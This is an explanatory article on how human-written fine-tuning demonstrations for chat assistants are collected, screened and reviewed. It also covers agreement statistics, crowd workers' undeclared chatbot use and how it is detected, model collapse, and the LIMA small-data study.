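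In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise answered its own question, while the trained user model stayed in role 94% of the time. When the assistant suggested a different topic instead, GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the trained model. Trainers can make similar mistakes when they give the user knowledge that only the assistant should have, or have the user accept whatever the assistant suggests.

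These differences affected how well an assistant performed. In simulated conversations about 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the trained user model did. The trained user model more often repeated required information (54.3% against 9.4%) and added demands of its own (43.8% against 1.1%), such as a name for a function or a ban on certain commands. Its conversations also varied more in length.

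Part of that drop may have little to do with realism. The trained user model passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a problem that the user never fully describes. Some of the user model's extra demands also made the task harder. Real users leave things out too, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so at the same rate.

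*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on a maths problem or a document. In the maths conversations, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 87.6 when it played the user. In the document conversations, the averages were 32.6 and 77.5. The simulated users were also too polite and explained their reasoning in full. When given a detailed profile of a particular person, GPT-4o wrote shorter, more lifelike messages, but it still had trouble imitating grammatical mistakes, sentence fragments and mathematics typed without formal notation.

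Surface errors may matter less than how the user interacts with the assistant. Dou and colleagues compared ratings of assistants from simulated conversations with people's own ratings. In the maths task, a profile of how the person interacted, including message length and how they asked for clarification, raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77, while a profile of writing style alone had little effect. The study was about testing assistants, not training them, but if the result carries over, a trainer playing the user would do better to hold back information and reply briefly than to add spelling mistakes.

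The 107 people in this study were themselves paid crowd workers. Their short, fragmentary messages suggest that payment doesn't prevent people from writing like ordinary users, at least when they have a live assistant to talk to. The researchers had found that random problems and topics led to shallow conversations, so they let workers choose a problem or topic and had those who wanted to write a document answer at least six questions about it first.

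### Training on real prompts

The main remedy is to take prompts from real users and have trainers write only the responses, as OpenAI did with some of its customers' prompts. The prompts then contain real users' misunderstandings and omissions. But, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, a trainer may misunderstand what the user wanted. Trainers who invent the user don't have this problem, because they choose the user's goal themselves.

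Consent limits which prompts developers can use. OpenAI took prompts only from its Playground, not from customers' finished products, because informed consent was easier to obtain in the Playground. This skewed the prompts toward people who were trying the model out. WildChat's users also chose to take part, and people who know that researchers will read their messages may avoid private matters.

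Privacy measures also make it hard to track individual users. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, but several people may share an address, and one person's address may change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, therefore treats its findings about individual WildChat users with caution. Without reliable user identities, it is also difficult for anyone building demonstrations to prevent a few heavy users from dominating the data.

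A large log can be unrepresentative too. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Naous and colleagues removed about a fifth of WildChat's English conversations as near-duplicates. In a later, larger release of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in daily traffic and discarded everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the activity that was not real conversation. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) warns that although WildChat covers 68 languages, it may not reflect how speakers of different languages use chatbots.

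Logs also reflect the model people were talking to. Users of a 2023 chatbot would have avoided requests it handled badly, much as GPT-3's customers avoided instructions. *Taskmaster-1* repeats an older warning that a system trained on conversations with its predecessor is likely to copy the predecessor's limitations. Later messages in a log are especially hard to reuse because they may not fit once a trainer has rewritten an earlier response. The trainer can keep the earlier responses as context and write only the last one, use just the opening message, or write both sides of the remaining conversation again.

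## How are trainers chosen and their conversations checked?

SFT raises the probability of whatever the trainer wrote, so the model can learn to repeat a mistake in a demonstration. Developers try to prevent this by testing applicants before hiring them and reviewing the conversations that trainers write. Projects differ a good deal in how they do both.

### Screening tests

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Some prompts touched on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted trainers who would notice when a response might offend or harm someone. They compared candidates in four ways:

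1. Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and responses, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had labelled the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several model responses to customers' prompts by overall quality. Again the researchers compared the results with their own.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that needed careful handling. The researchers scored each response from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
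4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive text. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, and used this question to assemble a team that could cover many areas.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two exercises and an average score of 6 on the third. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement from anonymised results. Only the third exercise tested writing, and all its prompts were sensitive, so a high score is evidence that a candidate can write tactfully, but not that they can explain a tax form or correct a computer program.

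Meta tested writing more thoroughly. *Llama 2* describes four tests:

| Test | Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| First | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Second | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, with two answers to write | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
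| Third | 31 questions on grading and ranking existing answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Fourth | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

In the fourth test, Meta's staff read every response and judged whether it was ready for use. Candidates chose which of the 18 prompts to answer, so they could avoid subjects they knew little about. This suits a job in which trainers also wrote the prompts, but it doesn't show how well they would answer a question someone else had chosen.

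Both companies chose trainers largely for their agreement with the companies' own staff, which favours candidates who share the staff's judgement and overlook the same things. OpenAI has some evidence that its screening didn't produce a team with unusual tastes. It hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test and used none of their work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the main team.

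Ouyang and colleagues also split their trainers into five groups and trained a model on the preferences of four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the trainers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Judgements therefore carried over fairly well from one group of trainers to another, but all the trainers came from the same two vendors, and the experiment tested how they chose between responses, not how they wrote them.

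### Learning the guidelines

Trainers who pass the tests still have to learn what counts as a good response on the project. OpenAI gave its contractors an introduction to the work and detailed instructions for each task, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room.

PLLuM's trainers, more than 50 people with employment contracts, spent four weeks learning the project's standards. All had university degrees, mostly in linguistics or other humanities, and those who wrote technical examples had studied computer science. Pęzik and colleagues summarize the guidelines. Trainers had to write formal Polish without typing errors, follow separate rules for lists, tables and mathematical formulas, and stay neutral on matters of opinion, such as whether coffee is better than tea. Polish verbs and adjectives often show the speaker's gender. When trainers could not avoid giving the assistant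 a gender, they used masculine forms by default, because the Polish word "model" is masculine.

According to *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), China Telecom, which built the Chinese and English TeleChat models, had new trainers attend a training session and then complete trial examples. The company kept only the trainers who did well. It left the trial examples out of the final dataset, so mistakes in them were not passed on to the model.

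### From draft to acceptance

Meta's reviewers had the most explicit procedure for handling a finished example. They could approve it only if it was consistent with the earlier conversation, followed the instructions in the prompt, contained no writing errors and broke none of the safety rules. If it needed only small changes to grammar or style, the reviewer made them and approved it. Otherwise, the reviewer rejected it and noted what the trainer should improve.

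A reviewer following these rules would have to judge each response alongside the others in the conversation. In the earlier tomato example, a leftover bucket in the third response looks wrong only when compared with the watering spike in the second.

In the PLLuM project, an experienced "super-annotator", always someone with a doctorate, reviewed every example and told its writer what to fix. The project produced 47,295 human-written examples, counting those that trainers adapted from existing datasets. At weekly meetings, trainers discussed current tasks and tried to keep their decisions consistent. Reviewers who know a language well can find faults that a spelling checker would miss. For example, Pęzik and colleagues print a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that opens with the hope that the reader is in good health. The sentence is grammatical, but it is a literal translation of an English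 formula that Polish writers don't use.

OpenAssistant could not review its work this way because it had thousands of volunteers and only a few moderators. Instead, it relied on volunteers to label each other's messages and rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale. If several people marked a message as spam, the software removed it. Moderators looked at messages that volunteers had flagged for hate speech, sexual content, private information or being in the wrong language. The project collected 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message.

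OpenAssistant's volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. They earned more for writing a response as the assistant than for writing an opening prompt, because a response took more work. To discourage careless contributions, OpenAssistant held back many of the points until other people had judged the message. Volunteers earned more if their response was ranked highly and could lose points if others marked it as spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

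Deleting a message in a conversation tree also removes every reply below it, including good ones. Kilcher and colleagues had to accept this because a reply makes no sense without the message it answers. Peer review catches some faults more easily than others. Reviewers can recognise an insult by reading it, but checking a medical claim takes research, so a confident mistake may get a high rating.

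TeleChat's examples went through two stages of review, one by reviewers and one by the engineers developing the model. Both groups checked for fluency, helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and subject-specific requirements. If they agreed that an example failed any criterion, the company excluded it. The process produced more than 100,000 examples.

Excluding faulty examples is simpler than repairing them, but if trainers make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, the accepted set will contain a smaller share of hard questions. PLLuM's feedback and Meta's edits allow difficult conversations to be corrected and kept, but they leave more of the reviewer's style in the text that the model learns to imitate.

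### Checks by software and models

Programs can check some requirements without a human reader. PLLuM's guidelines let trainers generate answers in data formats such as XML and JSON automatically, but required them to validate the result. A program can reliably check whether a file follows the format, but not whether it contains the right facts.

By 2025, PLLuM was also using a model to check examples. For one synthetic set, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote questions and answers from a list of topics and then validated them, with little human involvement. When trainers collected dialogues by chatting with early PLLuM models, people checked and improved the models' responses before the project used them. If a model writes a false answer because it has learned something wrong, it may well accept that answer when asked to check it, so the second method is safer.

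OpenAssistant tried a different kind of model after collecting its data. Kilcher and colleagues ran messages through Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, and compared 3,422 messages that volunteers or moderators had removed with 71,359 that they had kept. The average scores, on a scale up to 100%, were:

| Category | Removed messages | Kept messages |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.97% | 0.57% |
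| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.18% |
| Attack on an identity | 0.65% | 0.12% |

The removed messages had toxicity scores three to eight times as high as those of the messages that were kept, so moderation made the dataset less toxic. But their scores were still very low, and many of the messages were probably removed for other reasons, such as factual errors, bad grammar or the deletion of a message above them. The researchers conclude that toxicity scores alone aren't enough to decide which messages to remove.

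### What agreement statistics measure

Ouyang and colleagues report that their trainers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when ranking model responses. The rate was 77.3% in the group that took no screening test. The team considers these rates quite high for such a complex task, and compares them with 73% among researchers in earlier work on summaries. The rates don't show whether two trainers would write similar demonstrations, or good ones.

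Agreement depends partly on what people are judging, so the unscreened group's higher agreement doesn't mean the screening failed. Meta found that its trainers agreed more when one response was clearly better than the other. One of the two OpenAI groups may have seen responses that were easier to rank.

Some agreement also happens by chance. If two people choose between two responses by tossing coins, they will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

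$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 dialogues and make these decisions:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First reviewer rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
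| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 dialogues, so $p_o$ is 0.85. The first reviewer accepts 88% and the second 87%. If their decisions were independent, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the dialogues and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%. So $p_e$ is 0.7812, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

The 85% agreement gives too favourable a picture, because the purpose of a review is to find bad dialogues. Twenty dialogues were rejected by at least one reviewer, but the reviewers agreed on only five of those.

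Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on what share of the dialogues is acceptable. If the reviewers had both accepted 45 dialogues and both rejected 40, with the same 15 disagreements, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be about 0.70. A team whose trainers rarely make mistakes may therefore get a low kappa even with careful reviewers. The full table of decisions is more informative than percent agreement or kappa.

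For OpenAI's rankings, a rough calculation that ignores ties and assumes 50% agreement by chance gives a kappa of about 0.45 for the main team and 0.55 for the unscreened group.

Free writing is harder to measure. Pęzik and colleagues did not use agreement scores for PLLuM because such scores suit tasks with a fixed answer, not e-mails or long dialogues. Two trainers asked to decline a wedding invitation, for example, could both write acceptable notes that have few words in common. Trainers can also agree perfectly on a wrong answer, as when both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

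Conversations are even harder to compare. Once two trainers have written different first responses, the user's next message will probably differ too, so the trainers are no longer responding to the same prompt.

A project can instead ask two reviewers whether each note meets the guidelines and calculate kappa from their decisions. This measures whether the reviewers understand the guidelines the same way. It does not detect mistakes that both reviewers miss or faults in the guidelines.

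### Pay, incentives and unclear standards

OpenAI ran a voluntary, anonymous survey of its InstructGPT trainers, and 19 of the roughly 40 contractors replied. All 19 said the instructions were clear. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive, but all 19 were glad they had done it. The trainers were a small, carefully selected team in close contact with the researchers, so the survey is weak evidence about trainers in larger operations. The survey also did not compare the trainers' answers with the quality of what they wrote.

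OpenAssistant did not pay its volunteers and relied on their interest and a points system to motivate them. Many volunteers reported that writing as the assistant was the most enjoyable task, although it was also the most demanding. A small number of very active people contributed a large share of the data. Points reward activity, and Kilcher and colleagues admit that some users may have submitted text with automated tools.

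OpenAI rewrote its instructions to trainers during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. At first it asked trainers to mark responses as "potentially harmful", but they had to guess how customers would use the text. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. When collecting preference data for TeleChat, He and colleagues also simplified the task by having trainers sort responses into good, medium and bad instead of ranking them, to make the work easier and more accurate.

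Companies' standards for trainers can conflict even when each is clear. OpenAI's trainers put helpfulness first when they wrote demonstrations, while Meta's put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. TeleChat's trainers did the same as Meta's on subjects such as politics and violence. In one of Meta's published examples, a user asks for a brutal insult with swearing, and the trainer declines and suggests constructive feedback. A trainer following OpenAI's priorities might have written the insult. Reviewers at each company could approve their own trainer's version, and models trained on these examples would learn opposite responses to the same kind of request, even though both datasets had been carefully checked.

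### Do the checks produce a better model?

A direct test of review would train one copy of a pretrained model on a set of conversations before review and another copy on the same set after review, then ask people which model they preferred. Both versions of the set would need the same number of examples, because deleting bad ones also makes the set smaller. The available evidence comes from less controlled comparisons.

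Meta found that data from different vendors led to "markedly different" model performance. It also got notably better results after replacing millions of examples from outside datasets with a smaller number from its own vendors. *Llama 2* gives no scores for either comparison. Both comparisons suggest that the source of the demonstrations matters, but the sources may have differed in their prompts, writers and instructions as well as in how carefully anyone checked the work.

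As a further check, Meta's team compared 180 human-written examples with responses from the model trained on such data and found that the model's were often about as good. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations and put more of its trainers' effort into preference data.

OpenAssistant's ratings allow another comparison. Kilcher and colleagues trained Falcon 40B, an open pretrained model, on only the highest-ranked conversations. They trained a second copy on OpenAssistant data mixed with other datasets:

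| Test | Highest-ranked conversations only | Mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Average over seven language-understanding tasks | 74.04 | 74.40 |
| Vicuna Elo, a rating of chat responses | 1192 | 1053 |
| OpenAI Evals, a collection of tests | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The first model's chat rating was 139 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. It did worse on the other three tests, though only slightly on the first of these. This might mean that peer ranking selects for pleasant conversation rather than programming or reasoning, but the mixed data also covered different tasks. A fairer test would have compared the highest-ranked OpenAssistant conversations with a random selection of the same size.

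The link is even harder to judge for TeleChat. He and colleagues mention a complete fine-tuning dataset of 4,000,000 samples, so the roughly 100,000 that passed the two-stage review were probably a small part of it.

PLLuM's e-mail examples are the clearest evidence that a rule enforced by reviewers can change how a model writes, but the change did not always last. Later training on preference data sometimes brought English punctuation back, because trainers had chosen among responses from models that had learned mainly from English text. Preference training can therefore undo standards that apply only to demonstrations.

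Careful review also didn't make up for gaps in what the model already knew. On a 600-question test of Polish language and culture, Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.67 after fine-tuning on PLLuM's examples, while Meta's own chat version scored 47.83. When the team first continued pretraining on a large collection of Polish texts, the score after fine-tuning rose to 65.17. About half of the fine-tuning examples were human-written, and most of the others came from converted datasets, so these scores don't measure the effect of the reviewed half alone.

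PLLuM's safety tests suggest that reviewers can find every fault in individual conversations without noticing that the dataset has too few about dangerous requests. Only about 3% of PLLuM's human-written demonstrations dealt with adversarial prompts. Pęzik and colleagues sent 18,656 harmful prompts to four of their models and used a safety classifier to judge the responses. After SFT, the models gave unsafe responses to between 71% and 79% of the prompts, much the same as before SFT. After training on preference data with many safety-related prompts, the rate fell to about 1%, although the models also refused more harmless requests.

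## What happens when trainers use AI to write the demonstrations?

A trainer can paste the prompt into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own work. Reviewers usually assume that a person wrote the training conversations, and the chatbot's text may be good enough to pass review. The developer then gets a synthetic response after paying for a human one.

Developers sometimes provide AI help themselves, like the suggestions OpenAI gave ChatGPT's trainers. A developer that supplies a draft can store it and see what the trainer changed. If a trainer secretly uses a chatbot, the developer can't tell whether the trainer checked every sentence or read none of them, even if the submitted text is exactly the same.

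An AI-written draft might remind a trainer of a point they would have missed. It might also anchor them to its structure and opinions when they would otherwise have written something different. A developer could measure these effects by giving some trainers a draft and others an empty text box for the same prompts. Planting false statements in some drafts would show how often trainers overlook errors. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT reports no such comparison, and most of the evidence on AI-assisted writing comes from studies of undeclared AI use in other kinds of online work.

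### How many crowd workers use AI

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that crowd workers had used AI for 33 to 46% of the summaries in a small test. The researchers had 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words for a dollar per summary. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

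To detect AI use, the researchers trained a small language model to distinguish human text, including 128 summaries from a 2019 study, from 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. In tests, this detector was right 99% of the time, and 97% of the time on abstracts not in its training data. When they ran it on the 46 new summaries, it gave 21 (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. With so few summaries, these estimates are imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

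Keystroke records supported the detector's results. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting, and the detector classified all five as human. Pasting is weak evidence of AI use, since many workers pasted sentences from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared little text with the abstract, and the detector classified 10 of those as AI-written even at the stricter threshold.

A follow-up used Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers and estimated AI use at 33 to 35%. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task to see what would reduce it:

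| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Summarize "in your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use language models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimated rate by almost half. The vaguer request had little effect on its own. Asking workers afterwards was not reliable either. Of the 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted traces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using ChatGPT.

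More recent figures vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least 10 words, or who pasted text as many times as there were open questions. These criteria flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

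The task and the detection method both changed between 2023 and 2025, so the Prolific figure does not show that AI use fell. None of these studies measured AI use in writing demonstrations. Demonstrations may be even easier to hand to a chatbot than summaries, since the prompt is already a question for one. But trainers who have passed a screening test and deal regularly with the same reviewers have more to lose by using AI than someone filling in a single survey.

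### How AI use changes the text

Text that workers produce with AI seems to be more complete but less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords from the abstracts, compared with 31.2% for those classified as human. The summaries classified as AI-written were also more alike, with a uniformity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%. Part of that difference may come from the detector, which was trained to recognize text that looks like ChatGPT's.

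In their survey, Xu and Malkin compared answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. Suspected AI users wrote a median of 31 words and mentioned four themes, while other participants wrote 12 words and mentioned one. Yet the suspected AI users' answers were more alike in meaning and more often left out some things people commonly want. Only 11.1% asked operators to delete the data, compared with 29.6% of the others.

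The suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, though this difference was not statistically significant. They also did worse on a multiple-choice reading-comprehension question, which 67.4% of them answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answered this question easily, so the researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention. A trainer working this way would probably miss a false claim in a draft.

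However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of AI. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, where participants may have been less careful anyway. People also chose whether to use a chatbot.

Attempts to prevent AI use can make the work worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless or irrelevant answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. In the Prolific experiment, a direct request not to use AI lowered keyword retention by 6.2%, even among summaries the detector classified as human. Workers may have made less effort, or the request may have prevented some good AI-written summaries that the detector would have missed.

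### What trainers and their employers report

Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that companies that supply trainers to OpenAI have dismissed people for using AI. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor had used AI and showed Cox what they described as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

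Two of Cox's sources had worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI systems. Mercor told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

A document for people who review other contractors' work tells them not to use GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, or any similar tool, because "They are not reliable." Reviewers also must not use AI themselves, including translation software and the writing assistant Grammarly. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and the document tells them to judge the overall pattern.

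The work Cox describes is mainly rating ChatGPT's responses and reviewing other people's ratings, so AI use there would mostly distort preference data. His article is good evidence that trainers use AI without declaring it and that employers punish them for it, but it does not show what share of demonstrations is affected.

New Scientist interviewed three trainers in 2026 under the names Alice, Bob and Carol, and their accounts show how the practice spreads. According to a summary by HuffPost Greece, Carol first used AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income. She then found it easier to put everything through a chatbot. She now uses one model to help invent a scenario and another to produce the files that go with it.

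Bob used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His team checked random screenshots of workers' desktops, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. Alice said every company she had worked for had clear rules, but only careless people got caught. Three people's accounts can't establish how common any of this is, but if Alice is right, the number of dismissals probably understates how many workers break the rules.

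### Why detection is difficult

Veselovsky and colleagues' detector worked well because everyone had the same task and the researchers had summaries written before ChatGPT existed. General-purpose detectors had neither advantage. GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries the team had generated with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's detector identified 26% of AI-written texts. These 2023 figures may not hold for current detectors, but a project that collects demonstrations on thousands of subjects still has no matching set of human and AI-written answers to train a detector on.

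Even a fairly accurate AI detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 80 AI-written conversations and 45 human-written ones, so 36% of the flagged conversations will be human-written. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000, the detector would flag 16 of those and 49 human-written conversations, so about three quarters of the flagged conversations would be human-written.

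People who read the texts can make mistakes too. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study judged 11 of the flagged participants to be genuine and suspected six whom the other signs had not flagged. Nobody knows whether the raters or the other signs were right, because the study had no independent record of who had used AI. Researchers who collect text from crowd workers rely heavily on such impressions. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written responses, and 28 of those 44 named an AI-like style as a sign.

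Style is especially poor evidence of AI use in a demonstration. The better a trainer follows guidelines that ask for polite, neutral and error-free prose, the more the result looks like a chatbot's. Workers at Outlier, a platform for AI training jobs, risk being accused of cheating if their writing is "too good for a human being", according to Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes data workers' accounts of their jobs.

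A trainer falsely accused of using AI can lose their income. In the survey of researchers, 38.6% of those who had noticed AI-written responses had rejected work, and the same share had blocked workers. The document Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect AI, because the explanation would help people hide it. Without an explanation, an innocent trainer can do little to rebut the accusation. The project also suffers if it loses some of its best writers, or if those who stay start adding mistakes to look human.

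Records of how someone worked are better evidence of AI use than writing style, but they are intrusive and incomplete. Someone who drafts in a separate document and pastes in the result can look like an AI user. Blocking copying and pasting removes one of the most useful signs of AI use. When Xu and Malkin tested this measure, 13.7% of participants had no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the code that blocked pasting.

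### Does AI-written text ruin models?

Scientific American describes evidence that even small amounts of AI-generated training text eventually become "poisonous" to a model. In the best-known work behind this concern, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, which is that each round can distort what the models learn and gradually erase rare kinds of text. Researchers call this model collapse.

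A simplified calculation shows why rare kinds of responses disappear first, even when no model makes an error. Suppose that one response in 1,000 uses an unusual but helpful kind of explanation, and that each model learns the exact frequencies in its training data. If the first model generates 1,000 responses, the chance that none of them contains this explanation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on those responses would never produce it. If each new model learns only from 1,000 responses by the previous one, the chance that the explanation has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten rounds.

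Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), however, kept the original human data and added the models' output to it, and found that the error can then stay below a fixed limit. In the example above, the original explanation remains in every training set, although it becomes a smaller part of the data as synthetic responses accumulate. The synthetic text may still do harm even when the error is limited. Luo and colleagues also cite later work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in which collapse can persist unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

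The disagreement is partly about whether synthetic text replaces human text or is added to it. Snoswell, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the danger of catastrophic collapse may be overstated, because most research has studied what happens when synthetic text replaces human text. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data is enough to avoid collapse, and that the worst case is probably not happening in practice. But 10% may not be enough in every setting, because results depend on the task and on how developers select the synthetic text.

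Luo and colleagues studied the problem in SFT itself. They had models generate new instructions, used a stronger model to check the answers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on all the accumulated data. In one test on school mathematics, Llama 3 8B improved at skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at some where it was weak, such as algebra and scheduling. Overall scores did not collapse. A small Qwen model's average score on four tests rose from 71.10 to 71.45 with one simple way of generating data and to 71.20 with another, compared with 71.92 for training on human data.

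Undeclared AI use by trainers is less likely to cause collapse than the conditions in any of these experiments. The text often comes from another company's chatbot rather than the model in training, it is mixed with human work, and the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. The model is more likely to lose variety, or fail to improve at its weak skills, than to degenerate into nonsense.

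The more immediate harm is that the developer pays for human judgement and doesn't receive it. Suppose a developer's model gives wrong answers about tax on second homes, so the developer hires an accountant to write correct ones. If the accountant pastes in a chatbot's answer with the same mistake, the developer pays an expert's fee for it, and SFT makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Even if the answer is right, the developer could probably have generated it more cheaply, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out.

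Undeclared AI use also spoils comparisons between human and model responses. If a chatbot wrote some of the supposedly human responses, a developer testing whether people write better responses than its model is partly comparing one model with another, and may underestimate how much human writing adds.

Banning AI would not guarantee honest judgement either. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox they chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one, behaviour that no AI detector would catch.

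## How many demonstrations are needed, and which should be kept?

A developer has to decide how many demonstrations to pay for and which ones to train on. InstructGPT used about 12,700 and Llama 2 used 27,540, while collections of converted academic tasks can contain millions of examples. In 2023, several teams reported that a small, well-chosen set could do as well as one many times larger. Much of the later research is about data selection, or which of the collected examples to train on and in what proportions. Most of it uses synthetic responses, so its results may not hold for demonstrations written by people.

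### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. People had written nearly all the responses, but mostly not as demonstrations for an assistant:

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange forums, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange forums, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
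| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The researchers took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, along with the top answer to each. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They wrote their own responses in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious, and they declined at least part of each request.

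LIMA has few examples but a lot of text. Multiplying the numbers in the table gives about 685,000 response tokens, though the researchers cut texts longer than 2,048 tokens. The same calculation gives about 555,000 for InstructGPT's demonstrations, because most of the responses were short. About half of LIMA's response text came from wikiHow, and only a tenth came from the researchers' own answers.

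Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 synthetic examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked.

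These were impressive results for April 2023, when the researchers collected the other assistants' responses. But the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the groups gave them some shared ideas. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the evaluation included no standard benchmarks. People comparing two responses can overlook a mistake in a well-written one, so high ratings don't show that LIMA could do mathematics or recall facts as well as its competitors.

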